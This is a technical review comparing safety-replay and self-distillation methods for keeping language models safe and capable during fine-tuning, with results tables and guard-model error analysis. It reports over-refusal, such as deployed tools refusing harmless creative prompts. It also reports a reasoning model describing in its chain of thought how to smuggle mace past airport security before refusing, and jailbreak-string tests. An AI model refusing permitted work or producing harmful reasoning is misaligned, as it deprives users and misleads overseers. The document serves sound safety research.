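| Source of the replay answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the model before fine-tuning) | 39.00 |
| Llama 3, one answer per prompt | 38.81 |
| Llama 3, best of three by its own scoring | 39.06 |
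| Three models, best of nine by joint scoring | 39.21 |

Most of the improvement over single answers came from selection. Having Llama 3 select among its own answers added 0.25 points, and adding the other two models' answers contributed another 0.15. These differences are tiny, were measured on one model, and could easily be noise. Llama 3's single answers averaged 38.81, the same as Evol-Instruct, the best of the eight public datasets in the comparison.

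Without a comparison run on medical data alone, it is also unclear how much the replay prevented forgetting and how much Llama 3 learned something new from the stronger models' answers. Ding and Wang describe the use of GPT-4's answers as a form of knowledge distillation, in which one model learns from another. Distillation may be welcome if the fine-tuner wants a better assistant, but it doesn't preserve the original model's behavior.

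They also ran no safety test, and their selection method could be risky for safety prompts because judges that reward helpfulness might well score a detailed answer to a harmful request above a refusal. A fine-tuner using this method for safety would at least need to change the scoring criteria.

### Telling the model to refuse

ThinkSafe has the original model write the answers. It instructs the model to refuse harmful prompts, then trains it on the safe answers with that instruction removed. Lee and colleagues hypothesise that a model that complies with a harmful request may still be able to recognise the harm. The instruction brings out that ability, and training teaches the model to use it by default.

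ThinkSafe is meant for reasoning models, so its training data includes the chain of thought. Removing the chain of thought from the refusals usually made the models less safe. The safety average combines the rates of harmful answers on three tests with the rate of over-refusal on a fourth, so lower is better. After normal ThinkSafe training, the averages were 29.5% and 19.1% for the 7B and 8B versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which are smaller models trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Without the reasoning, the averages rose to 44.4% and 33.7%. Qwen3-0.6B became slightly safer without the reasoning, but it got worse at reasoning tasks.

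#### The KL argument

Lee and colleagues use KL divergence to argue that the original model is the natural source of safe answers. Suppose that the guard model accepts the original model's answer to some prompt with probability α. Throw away the answers it rejects, rescale the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1, and call the result p₀⁺. Then for any source r whose answers are all acceptable,

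KL(r ‖ p₀) = −ln α + KL(r ‖ p₀⁺)

The term −ln α comes from requiring safe answers and is the same for every source. The other term is zero only when r equals p₀⁺, so the source of acceptable answers closest to the original model is the original model itself with its rejected answers removed.

For example, suppose the original model complies with a harmful request half the time, refuses with an explanation 40% of the time and refuses curtly 10% of the time. Then α is 0.5 and the unavoidable KL divergence from the original model is 0.693. Among the model's refusals, 80% are explained and 20% are curt. Using an outside model whose refusals are 20% explained and 80% curt adds 0.832. Both sources always refuse, but the outside model also changes how the fine-tuned model refuses.

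ThinkSafe doesn't quite achieve the minimum, because the instruction to refuse also changes the answers. If it shifted the refusals in this example to 60% explained and 40% curt, it would add 0.105. Lee and colleagues compare the average divergence for an outside model's answers with the average for ThinkSafe's, and show that the difference is

(1 − λ)G_b + λG_h − λH

Here λ is the share of harmful prompts, G_b and G_h are the extra divergence that the outside model causes on harmless and harmful prompts respectively, and H is the extra divergence that the instruction causes. ThinkSafe stays closer to the original model whenever this expression is positive. Harmless prompts never count against ThinkSafe, because the model answers them without any instruction.

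The proof doesn't show how large these quantities are for real models. As indirect evidence, Lee and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. Qwen3-1.7B's perplexity was 1.55 on ThinkSafe's training data and 7.35 on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 safety examples from a larger model. But repetitive text also has low perplexity, and refusals written under the same instruction may be repetitive. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that a smaller divergence doesn't guarantee a safer or more capable model.

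#### Comparisons with outside teachers

In distillation, the model that supplies the answers is the teacher. Lee and colleagues took their prompts from SafeChain, which also includes answers from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. Training on DeepSeek-R1's answers worsened Qwen3-8B's safety average from 19.6% to 29.4%, even though a filter had kept only prompts that the teacher consistently answered safely. Training on its own answers, produced without the instruction to refuse and put through the same kind of filter, left Qwen3-8B only slightly less safe than before. Using the model's own answers seems to have helped, but the large improvement described earlier came only with the instruction, so the instruction probably accounts for more of ThinkSafe's success.

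Lee and colleagues also gave the instruction to outside teachers, having Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B write safety data for each other. The DeepSeek model's safety average improved by 14.3 points with Qwen's answers, compared with 8.0 points with its own, so a safer teacher can evidently make a model safer than its own answers do. But both models lost reasoning ability when trained on the other's answers. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score dropped by 22.6 points, whereas training on its own answers lowered it by half a point.

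Over-refusal is another cost of outside answers. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, retested ThinkSafe against STAR-1 on three reasoning models:

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, STAR-1 | Harmful requests handled safely, ThinkSafe | Harmless requests refused, STAR-1 | Harmless requests refused, ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.3% | 79.5% | 22.8% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.8% | 93.0% | 13.2% | 2.8% |
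| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92.0% | 70.4% | 29.2% | 4.2% |

Training on STAR-1 made two of the three models much safer than training on the other dataset did, but it also made all three refuse far more harmless requests. The two datasets differ in their prompts and size as well as in who wrote the answers, so it is hard to say how much of this is due to the answers.

The closest test of whether it matters who writes the answers covers only harmless prompts. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering ordinary questions about politics. Refusal training alone made the model refuse far too much, so they added harmless prompts from SafeChain. When trained on its own answers to these prompts, the model refused 5.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 15.2% when trained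 on the answers supplied with the dataset. In a second version, which also paired generic refusals with harmful prompts that the model had failed to refuse, switching to the model's own answers to the harmless prompts lowered the rate from 25.2% to 4.4%.

The gain came with a modest increase in harmful answers, and López-Ávila and colleagues warn that the datasets are not perfectly matched. For harmless prompts, they trained the model to match the token probabilities of a frozen copy of the original model, even when the answers came from outside. It seems to matter to train the model on text it would plausibly write itself, which is closer to what it will produce in use.

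*SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from different authors on sensitive prompts, aiming to make models more helpful without making them less safe. In its method, the model rewrites a sensitive prompt to bring out a legitimate need behind it, then uses the new prompt to improve its original answer. The model trains on the original prompt with the improved answer if a judge model rates that answer as more helpful than the first. For instance, when asked about the typical fashion of a particular race, Llama-3.1-8B originally refused, but its improved answer gave a cultural overview with caveats.

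After this training, the judge preferred Llama-3.1-8B's new answers to its old ones 89.7% of the time, compared with 83.4% when Qwen3.5-122B did the rewriting. Phi-4 and two Qwen3.5 models also did better with their own answers, while two Mistral models gained little or nothing from them. Manoranjan and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers suit its style and safety limits better, which makes them easier to learn. But SHARD deliberately changes how a model handles sensitive requests, so this rewriting step would not suit a fine-tuner who wants to preserve the original behaviour.

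Similarly, the AI company Thinking Machines found that a model's own answers preserved its chat ability better than a larger model's did. Together, these experiments suggest that another model's answers can add safety that the original model lacks but are more likely to disturb its other behaviour, so the original model's answers are the better default for replay.

#### The limits of ThinkSafe

ThinkSafe needs a model that can already refuse harmful requests. Lee and colleagues don't expect it to work on a pre-trained model with no safety training, because the instruction would have few refusals to draw out. The guard model also limits the quality of the data, since the fine-tuned model will learn any unsafe answer the guard misses. They tested only LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged, and full fine-tuning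 may behave differently.

Answers stored from any frozen copy are on-policy when training begins, but they become more off-policy as the model changes. One alternative is to have the current model write new answers throughout training and match its token probabilities to those of a frozen copy that has the instruction to refuse. On Qwen3-0.6B, this gave a safety average of 28.9%, close to ThinkSafe's 29.7%, and a slightly better reasoning score, but it took 37.2 hours, compared with about three for ThinkSafe. Lee and colleagues got most of the benefit in about three and a half hours by keeping the stored answers and matching token probabilities on the harmless prompts. That version had a safety average of 26.4%.

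Liu and colleagues developed EOPSA to make the on-policy method more efficient. They found that the more of an unsafe answer the current model had written, the less often the teacher could steer it back to a safe one. EOPSA therefore starts with short answers and allows longer ones only once the teacher can usually steer them back. They also found that about 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the divergence between the two models, and that over half of the divergence in these tokens was unrelated to safety. Much of that unrelated divergence was a change in style caused by the instruction. EOPSA trains only on the roughly 2% of tokens where the teacher begins to refuse or assess the risk, such as a "But" or "Wait" where the current model would have continued.

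EOPSA handled 98.1% of harmful requests safely on Qwen3-4B and 96.1% on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. It also refused more harmless requests than ThinkSafe, at 6.2% and 14.6% respectively. These results are a reason for caution about storing probabilities from a model told to refuse, because those probabilities record side effects of the instruction along with the refusals. Probabilities from the original model without any instruction don't have this problem, and the style they record is part of what replay should preserve.

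### Rewriting the task answers

All of these methods leave the answers in the new task's dataset unchanged. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) instead had the original model rewrite those answers in its own words, and added no safety examples. They hypothesized that fine-tuning does damage partly because the task answers, written by people or other models, differ in style from the original model's, so training changes the model's style as well as teaching it the task. Training on the same content in the model's own words should change the weights less.

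The fine-tuner gives the original model each task prompt with its reference answer and asks it to write its own response, using the reference as a guide. Each response then goes through a simple check. For maths problems, the final result must match the one in the reference answer, and if it doesn't, the reference answer stays in the dataset. The fine-tuner then trains the model on the rewritten answers, without the references in the prompts.

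Yang and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-2-7b-chat. Before fine-tuning, the model responded safely to 99.81% of harmful requests. This fell to 82.12% after ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, a maths dataset, and to 87.12% after fine-tuning on rewritten answers. With a jailbreak string added to the requests, the rates were 88.85% before fine-tuning, 54.81% after ordinary fine-tuning and 65.58% after fine-tuning on rewritten answers. In both cases, rewriting prevented less than a third of the drop.

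Rewriting the answers worked better on general instruction data. After training on Dolly, the safe rate was 81.73% with the original answers and 96.35% with rewritten ones. For Alpaca, the rates were 86.54% and 96.15%. These numbers are probably less reliable than a guard model's would be, because Yang and colleagues identified safe responses by searching for keywords. That method could miss an unusually worded refusal, or count a harmful answer as safe because it contains an apology.

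The effect on general helpfulness was much larger. Training on GSM8K's original answers cut the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 66.04% to 23.38%, while training on rewritten answers left it at 66.73%. Maths accuracy was also higher with the rewritten answers, at 34.4% compared with 31.9%. But rewriting did not always prevent forgetting. After training on programming problems, the model's score for using software tools fell from 19.6% to 3.6% with the original answers and to 8.0% with rewritten ones.

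Rewriting needs no safety prompts or guard model, but it does require a model that can restate the answers correctly. A model is least likely to do this for tasks that are entirely new to it, and those tasks are often the reason for fine-tuning. Rewriting also gives the model no practice at refusing. A fine-tuner could use both methods, rewriting the task answers to reduce the damage and replaying safety examples to repair what remains.

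## Filtering and correcting the synthetic examples

Some of the prompts a model generates are garbled, repetitive or off topic, and some of its answers are unsafe. In the GR-SAP experiments, filtering the prompts made little difference, but correcting the answers made one model far safer.

### Filtering the prompts

Fang and colleagues start with 19,456 prompts per model and apply the filters in this order:

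1. Perplexity. A small separate model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, measures how predictable each prompt is. The filter drops the most predictable 5%, which tend to be trivial, and the least predictable 5%, which tend to be noise.
2. Near-duplicates. An embedding model compares the prompts with each other. When two have a cosine similarity above 0.85 (1 is the maximum), the filter keeps only one.
3. Relevance. The same embedding model compares each prompt with the name of its domain, such as "theft". The filter drops prompts with a similarity below 0.5.

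The second filter matters because GR-SAP gives the model the same instruction 512 times for each domain, which makes repetitive examples likely. The filter may also reduce overlap between domains such as economic crime and financial crime.

The third test is rough because it compares a whole request with a word or two. For example, OLMo 2 generated a request under "human trafficking" for ways to travel between two points without detection. The request never mentions trafficking. Indirect requests like this seem the most likely to fall below the threshold, and their harm may also be the hardest for a model to recognise.

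### Replacing unsafe answers

The guard model, WildGuard, reads each answer together with its prompt and labels the answer safe or unsafe. It typically flagged fewer than 10% of the answers. The fine-tuner can delete the flagged examples, or keep their prompts and replace the answers.

Fang and colleagues tried both and chose replacement. They give the model the same prompt again, followed by "The above request is harmful. Please refuse it." They then add the resulting refusal to the replay set with the original prompt, but not the added instruction. They don't describe running the guard again, so an unsafe answer could stay in the data if the model ignored the instruction. ThinkSafe avoids this problem by running the guard on the responses the model generates after being instructed to refuse.

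Deleting unsafe answers keeps them out of training, but it also leaves no examples of how to handle the requests that the model got wrong. Fang and colleagues call these requests "difficult" and the ones the model already answers safely "easy". To give the difficult cases more weight, they draw half of the replay examples from the corrected answers, if there are enough of them. If 8% of the answers needed correction, a random draw of 700 examples would include about 56 corrected ones, while equal sampling would include 350.

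### How much each step helped

To measure the effect of each step, Fang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with replay data from each stage of the process. These are the harmful scores averaged over the five tasks:

| Replay data | Llama 3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 | 0.95 |
| Raw self-generated examples | 5.91 | 0.55 |
| With the perplexity filter | 5.72 | 0.54 |
| With near-duplicates also removed | 6.24 | 0.55 |
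| With the relevance filter as well | 5.99 | 0.57 |
| All filters, unsafe answers deleted | 4.99 | 0.55 |
| All filters, unsafe answers replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 |

For Llama 3, most of the gain came from correcting the unsafe answers and little from replay itself. The full procedure lowered the score by 5.70 points, of which raw replay contributed only 0.37. Deleting the unsafe answers helped modestly, improving the score on four of the five tasks. Replacing them rather than deleting them lowered the average score by a further 4.41 points and did not consistently reduce task accuracy.

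Llama 3's score before fine-tuning was 3.73, so raw replay undid only about a seventh of the damage and deletion about half. One possible reason is that the synthetic prompts are plain and direct. If the fine-tuned model still refuses most plain requests and fails mainly on jailbreaks, practising those refusals won't teach it much.

OLMo 2 shows the opposite pattern. Raw replay accounted for 0.40 of the 0.45 total improvement, probably because the model had given few unsafe answers to correct.

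The prompt filters had no clear effect on either model. Switching filters changed Llama 3's score by about half a point at most, which is less than the typical difference between repeated runs on the same task. The filters may still make the data more varied, but this experiment doesn't show that variety made the models safer.

The comparison between deletion and replacement is also flawed because replacement came with equal sampling, which gave the corrected prompts much more weight than a random draw would have. Fang and colleagues did not test correction without the extra weight, so it is unclear how much of the 4.41 points came from the correction and how much from the weighting.

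Other experiments also favour replacement. In ThinkSafe, discarding unsafe answers left Qwen3-8B slightly less safe than before, while having the model write refusals made it much safer. Pham and colleagues made their refusal-only version of BeaverTails by having GPT-4o mini rewrite about 3,000 unsafe answers as refusals, for about $0.70. At every sample size, this version beat the pairs that BeaverTails labels safe, although the two sets had different prompts and many of the answers labelled safe weren't refusals.

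### The crime novel

Replacing an answer with a refusal only helps if the model should have refused. The hardest published case is a vivid murder scene that Llama 3 agreed to write for a crime novel. Fang and colleagues present this as a failure that correction should fix, which would mean training Llama 3 to refuse the request.

This would probably not repair an error. GR-SAP described a made-up refusal to Llama 3, so the only evidence of what Llama 3's developer wanted is that the model agreed to help. Violent scenes are also common in crime fiction, and a vivid one does not necessarily teach anyone how to kill.

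But fiction can also disguise a harmful request. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI guard model that passed crude, sexually suggestive material because it was framed as comedy. Someone claiming to be a novelist could similarly ask for a working poison recipe. The right label therefore depends on what the answer contains, and the published extract stops after Llama 3 promises a detailed description. Unless the rest of the answer contained something dangerous in real life, replacing it with a refusal would create over-refusal.

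GR-SAP's correction step can easily lead to this mistake because it treats every unsafe answer as proof of a harmful request, when a model can also give an unsafe answer to a reasonable one. WildGuard judges prompts and answers separately, so a fine-tuner could use refusals only where it labels both harmful, and ask the model for a better answer to the other prompts. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), which studies how the structure of refusals in safety data affects false refusals, makes a similar distinction. It rewrites answers to harmful requests as refusals with at least two sentences of explanation and leaves answers to safe requests unchanged.

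The better answer could also fall between full compliance and refusal. In an example from *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), someone asks how to obliterate a city in a strategy board game. The model gives game advice and adds a separate caution about the violence. For the crime novel, the model might write the scene but leave out technical detail.

Some deployed systems already refuse legitimate creative work. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, found that Claude Fable 5 refused four harmless prompts because a safety filter wrongly flagged them as cyber abuse. GPT image 2 refused to produce a map for an escape from a mental hospital.

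The harmful score can't be used to tell whether GR-SAP causes over-refusal, because a model that refused every request would score zero. Fang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, but Lee and colleagues found that it varies widely with the training method. With Qwen3-0.6B, training on immediate refusals raised the refusal rate on XSTest's harmless requests from 5.2% to 83.6%, while ThinkSafe raised it only to 6.4%. Like ThinkSafe, GR-SAP has the model write its own refusals, but it lacks ThinkSafe's harmless prompts, so neither result is good evidence of how GR-SAP affects over-refusal.

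### Guard-model errors

Even with a clear policy on what to refuse, the guard will make mistakes. Suppose a fine-tuner has 700 answers, of which 56 (8%) are unsafe, and the guard catches 80% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags 5% of the 644 safe ones. After correction, about 11 unsafe answers will remain, and about 32 safe answers will have been replaced with refusals.

In this example, about 42% of the 77 corrections are mistakes. In general, if a share u of the answers is unsafe, and the guard catches a share c of those and wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones, the proportion of mistaken corrections is

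f(1 − u) / [ f(1 − u) + cu ]

The proportion of wrong corrections rises as the model gets safer. If only 1% of the answers were unsafe, 86% of the same guard's corrections would be wrong. Correction therefore makes more sense for a model like Mistral, which often complies with harmful requests, than for one like OLMo 2.

If the fine-tuner sampled equally, drawing half of a 700-example replay set from corrected answers with these error rates, about 146 examples would be mistaken refusals instead of 32.

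#### Measured error rates

Recent tests suggest that real guards make at least as many errors as the one in this example. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested four guards on about 200 items, half of them harmful, from each of six public safety benchmarks. Wu and colleagues tested 18 guards on answers from four reasoning models, two of which had been modified to stop refusing. The first three rows below use Hu's error rates, and the last row uses those of the most balanced guard in TRACE. The two columns on the right show the results of applying these rates to the same 700 answers.

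| Guard | Unsafe items missed | Safe items wrongly flagged | Unsafe answers left | Good answers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 10.9% | 13.1% | 6 | 84 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34.5% | 4.8% | 19 | 31 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50.2% | 3.8% | 28 | 24 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 10.6% | 14.8% | 6 | 95 |

None of these guards has both error rates below 10%. A fine-tuner can choose one that lets more unsafe answers through or one that turns more good answers into refusals. ShieldGemma misses so many unsafe answers partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. A guard's policy should therefore match the domains in the replay set.

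WildGuard may miss more unsafe answers in replay data than the table suggests. Most of Hu's items are prompts or statements rather than model answers, and WildGuard's training data overlaps with one of the benchmarks. In TRACE, WildGuard's F1 score was 86.4% on prompts but only 69.9% on answers. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unsafe items caught. WildGuard missed unsafe answers considerably more often than it flagged safe ones.

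WildGuard's false alarms are probably less of a problem for GR-SAP than the table suggests. At Hu's rates, WildGuard would flag about 134 of the 700 answers, or 19%, while Fang and colleagues typically saw less than 10% flagged. Many of the safe answers in their data are also already refusals, so replacing them with other refusals does little harm.

The damage comes from false alarms on helpful answers to borderline requests, and WildGuard seems weak on these requests. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guards on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as one asking how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard classified only 77% of them correctly, compared with about 95% for Llama Guard 3.

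Some of these errors are disagreements about the labels. *GLiGuard* (2026) examined its guard's apparent mistakes and found that many came from ambiguous or arguably wrong labels. Hu had two large language models relabel 25 items from the Aegis benchmark, and the models agreed with each other much more than with the official labels. The crime novel could easily cause the same disagreement.

#### Using one guard for two jobs

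GR-SAP uses WildGuard both to select the answers to correct and to score the fine-tuned models. If WildGuard misses some kind of harm, answers containing it stay in the replay data, and the harmful score also leaves out such answers from the fine-tuned model. Llama 3's score of 0.58 may therefore be too low.

Fang and colleagues scored the four models before fine-tuning with both WildGuard and Llama Guard 3. The two guards ranked the models in the same order, but their scores sometimes differed greatly. Mistral's average harmful score was 37.25 with WildGuard and 23.60 with Llama Guard 3, and on the BeaverTails prompts alone, the scores were 31.38 and 8.90. Scoring the fine-tuned models with a second guard would be an easy check on the main result.

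Reasoning models are harder to filter because their chains of thought can be unsafe even when their final answers are safe. In one TRACE example, a model asked how to hide mace from airport security described ways to do it in its reasoning, then refused in its answer. A guard that reads only the answer would pass this example, and replay would then train the model on the harmful reasoning. Most guards in TRACE classified reasoning less accurately than answers, and WildGuard's F1 score fell to 59.6%.

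A replay set is small enough for a person to check some of it by hand. Reading the 77 flagged answers in the example would take perhaps an hour or two and could catch most of the mistaken refusals. The 11 missed answers are harder to find among the 623 that the guard passed, but the guard's confidence scores could help the reviewer decide where to start. When Hu set aside the half of the items that the general-purpose model Gemma-2-9B was least confident about, its error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4%.

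## Training on the mixture

Once the replay set is ready, the fine-tuner has to decide how much of it to use and how to train on it. The simplest method shuffles the replay examples into the new task's data. In a method that takes more compute, the model being fine-tuned writes new answers during training, and the original model scores them token by token.

### The mixed loss

Fang and colleagues choose a total number of training examples, N, and a mixing ratio, r. They draw rN examples from the replay set and (1 − r)N from the new task, then run ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the combined data. If L_task and L_replay are the average losses on the two kinds of example, the average loss over the whole set is

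(1 − r) × L_task + r × L_replay

Dividing by (1 − r) leaves the best weights unchanged and shows how heavily replay counts relative to the task:

L_task + λ × L_replay, with λ = r/(1 − r)

For GSM8K, N was 7,168. At r = 0.1, the mixture has about 717 replay examples and 6,451 maths problems, and λ is about 0.11. At r = 0.3, it has about 2,150 replay examples, and λ is about 0.43.

The formula counts every example equally, but training code often averages the loss over tokens, which gives long answers more weight. Three of the five tasks in the GR-SAP experiments have single-letter answers. If those answers are two tokens long, counting the end marker, and the replay answers average 100 tokens, then at r = 0.1 replay would supply about 85% of the tokens in the loss, and the effective λ would be about 5.6. A ratio that works for one task could therefore be much too high or too low for another.

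### Why replay penalises drift

The expected loss on self-generated replay equals the KL divergence from the original model plus a constant. Writing out the divergence between the original model, p₀, and the model in training, p_θ, shows why:

KL(p₀ ‖ p_θ) = Σ p₀(y) log p₀(y) − Σ p₀(y) log p_θ(y)

The first sum depends only on the original model, and the rest of the expression is the expected replay loss. A finite set of replay answers gives an unbiased estimate of that loss.

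At the start of training, the two models are identical and their divergence is zero, so on average replay does not push the weights in any direction. It begins to push back once the new task has moved them. For a small movement d, the divergence grows roughly as ½fd², where f measures how sensitive the answers are to that movement. If the task loss falls steadily by g for each unit of movement, the combined loss changes by −gd + ½λfd², which is lowest at d = g/(λf), so doubling λ halves the drift in this simple picture.

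The derivation covers only the replay prompts, and it assumes the answers come from the original model. GR-SAP's corrected answers break that assumption because training on them deliberately moves the model away from its original behaviour.

### Text from an empty prompt

In *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, Bansal and Sanghavi (2026) extend this argument from answers to everything a model might write. They give the original model only the token that marks the start of a text and let it continue. There is no prompt or user turn, so they apply the loss to every token, as in pre-training. If the generated texts are fair samples of the model's output, this loss penalises the KL divergence over all possible texts.

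Their first test used Olmo-1B, a small pre-trained model with almost no ability in maths. They fine-tuned it on about 400,000 maths problems and measured how much it forgot on tests of common sense, academic knowledge and reasoning. Since Olmo-1B's pre-training data is public, they could also replay the real thing:

| Training data | Average on earlier tasks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 29.50 | 1.59 |
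| Maths only | 23.55 | 29.49 |
| Maths and real pre-training data | 24.73 | 15.09 |
| Maths and the model's old answers to the same problems | 25.05 | 19.71 |
| Maths and text from an empty prompt | 28.24 | 29.34 |

The generated text prevented nearly four fifths of the forgetting, with almost no loss in maths performance. The method that came closest used no replay and instead penalised the distance that the weights moved. It scored 27.28 on earlier tasks and 28.43 on GSM8K.

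The advantage of generated text over real pre-training data is somewhat smaller than the table suggests. Bansal and Sanghavi tried four amounts of generated text and reported the best, which was half the size of the maths dataset. They used as much real data as maths data, and with that same amount of generated text, the model scored 27.38 on earlier tasks and 26.00 on GSM8K. Nearly nine tenths of the gap in the table comes from one benchmark, BBH, where the model scored 23.19 with generated text and 10.69 with real data. BBH requires an exact match with the reference answer, so part of the difference may come from how the model formats its answers.

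Bansal and Sanghavi suspect the real data did worse because it is noisy and highly varied. A related reason, suggested by the KL derivation, is that real text is not sampled from the model, so training on it moves the weights even when the model has not drifted.

Their estimate of the divergence is only approximate because they used top-p sampling at 0.95, which keeps the most likely tokens at each step until their probabilities add up to 95% and discards the rest. Training on this text pulls the model towards a version of itself that never picks unlikely tokens. Changing the sampling temperature between 0.6 and 1.2 moved the average by only about half a point, so the distortion may not matter much for general ability.

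Top-p truncation could matter more for safety, since Fang and colleagues used the same top-p setting for their replay answers. Suppose a model begins 96% of its answers to a prompt with the same refusal token and complies in the other 4%. Top-p sampling at 0.95 would keep only the refusal token, so the stored answers would make the model look safer on that prompt than it is.

Bansal and Sanghavi also trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, on medical problems. Its accuracy on AIME, a maths competition, fell from 45.00% to 35.83% with the medical data alone but rose to 51.67% when they added generated text. The AIME test has only 30 problems, each attempted four times, so these numbers are noisy. Medical accuracy also improved, from 48.13% without replay to 52.48% with it. This may be because replay preserved the model's tendency to correct itself. The original model wrote "Wait" 4.89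 times per medical answer, compared with 2.37 times after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.22 times after fine-tuning with replay.

Neither experiment tested safety, and Olmo-1B has no safety training to lose.

#### Two answers to the same prompt

A fine-tuner might instead try to preserve the original model by also training on its old answers to the new task's prompts. With Olmo-1B, this did worse on both measures than adding text generated from an empty prompt. Each maths problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with Olmo-1B's old answer, which was almost always wrong because the model had solved fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems. With equal numbers of correct solutions and old answers, the loss is lowest when the model splits its probability evenly between the two. Bansal and Sanghavi blame this conflict for the poor results.

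Training on the old answers also penalises the model for diverging on maths problems, where the fine-tuner wants it to change, and does not directly preserve its behaviour on other prompts. Yang and colleagues avoided this conflict by replacing the reference answers with rewritten ones instead of adding a second set.

Safety replay usually avoids this conflict too, because few maths problems resemble harmful requests. But some tasks involve requests similar to those the original model refuses. A hospital might fine-tune a model to answer questions about lethal doses while the replay set contains refusals of almost identical questions. The fine-tuner would then have to remove the conflicting refusals or accept a model that answers such questions inconsistently.

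### How much replay to use

Fang and colleagues varied r from 0 to 0.3 on OLMo 2 and Llama 3 and found that more replay was often worse. This conflicts with the simple picture above, in which more replay should always mean less drift.

A ratio of 0.1 was enough to preserve safety. OLMo 2's harmful score on WildJailbreak fell from 2.94 to 1.67 in the GSM8K run and from 3.02 to 1.38 in the MATH run. In most cases, harmful scores rose again as the ratio approached 0.3. Llama 3's score on WildJailbreak rose from 0.86 to 8.07 in the GSM8K run and from 0.62 to 4.54 in the MATH run. The excess replay in the GSM8K run undid most of the improvement, though 8.07 is still lower than the 10.50 that Llama 3 scored before fine-tuning.

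Fang and colleagues suggest that a large amount of replay data adds noise, which makes the model worse at distinguishing unsafe content from safe content. They did not test this explanation.

Another possibility is that the corrected answers ran out, though this is an inference from the set-up rather than a finding. GR-SAP draws half of its replay examples from corrected answers if there are enough. In the GSM8K run, half is about 358 examples at r = 0.1 and 1,075 at r = 0.3. If 10,000 of the 19,456 prompts passed filtering and the guard flagged 5% of the answers to them, there would be 500 corrected answers. That would be enough for half the replay set at r = 0.1 but less than a quarter at r = 0.3. Uncorrected answers, which had done little for Llama 3 on their own, would fill the rest.

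This explanation holds only if the corrected answers' share of the replay set matters more than their number, because the model would still see more of them at r = 0.3 than at r = 0.1. One test would be to generate more prompts, keep that share at half, and see whether the harmful score still rises.

Evidence from *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also suggests that safety needs little replay. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples made models answer harmful requests, and further training on only 10 safety examples reduced the rate of harmful answers to zero. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough for recovery. Starting each answer with a fixed phrase such as "I'm sorry" also greatly reduced harmful answers. Since a fixed phrase adds no knowledge of what is harmful, the paper concludes that the models could still recognise harmful requests but no longer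 reliably refused them. Restoring the connection between recognition and refusal may take far fewer examples than teaching it did.

General abilities may need more replay, though even a little helps. For Olmo-1B, generated text equal to a tenth of the maths data (r ≈ 0.09) prevented about two thirds of the forgetting. Using twice as much generated text as maths data (r ≈ 0.67) protected the earlier tasks about as well but cut the GSM8K score to 22.52. Bansal and Sanghavi kept the number of training steps constant, so more replay meant less training on maths. They saw no sharp loss of the old abilities at high ratios, which makes it less likely that a lot of replay is harmful in itself.

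### Having the original model score new answers

Stored replay shows the fine-tuned model how the original would answer, but it does not correct the answers that the fine-tuned model now gives. On-policy distillation does. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes a version with four steps:

1. The fine-tuned model writes an answer to a prompt.
2. A frozen teacher, here the original model, reads the answer and computes the probability that it would have given to each token.
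3. Each token receives a score, which is the log of the original model's probability minus the log of the fine-tuned model's.
4. A reinforcement-learning update makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

Suppose again that the original model refuses a prompt with probability 0.9, the fine-tuned model refuses it with probability 0.6, and the first token determines whether the answer is a refusal. On-policy distillation scores a refusal ln(0.9/0.6) ≈ 0.41 and a compliant answer ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ −1.39, so it most heavily penalizes the compliant answers that fine-tuning has made more common. The fine-tuned model's average score is −0.311, which is −KL(fine-tuned ‖ original), so raising the score reduces this divergence. Stored replay instead reduces KL(original ‖ fine-tuned).

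Scoring takes little compute because the original model only has to process each answer once, and the fine-tuner can score unfinished answers. Generating new answers throughout training is slower than reusing stored ones. The method works best when the fine-tuned model still shows the old behaviour some of the time, because a model that has stopped refusing altogether, for example, produces no refusals to reward.

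#### The company assistant

Thinking Machines used this method while building an assistant that knew the company's internal documents. They began with Qwen3-8B, which already followed instructions well. They measured its knowledge with questions about the documents and its assistant behaviour with IF-eval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions.

Training on the documents alone taught the model many of the facts but cut its IF-eval score almost in half. Thinking Machines did not have Qwen3's original training data, so they took prompts from Tulu 3, a public collection of chat and instruction data, and had Qwen3-8B answer them. They then trained a new copy on a mixture of 70% documents and 30% chat replay. Finally, they ran on-policy distillation on the Tulu 3 prompts, without any company documents, and used the original Qwen3-8B to score the new copy's answers.

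| Model | Questions about the documents | IF-eval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents and 30% replay | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixed model after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

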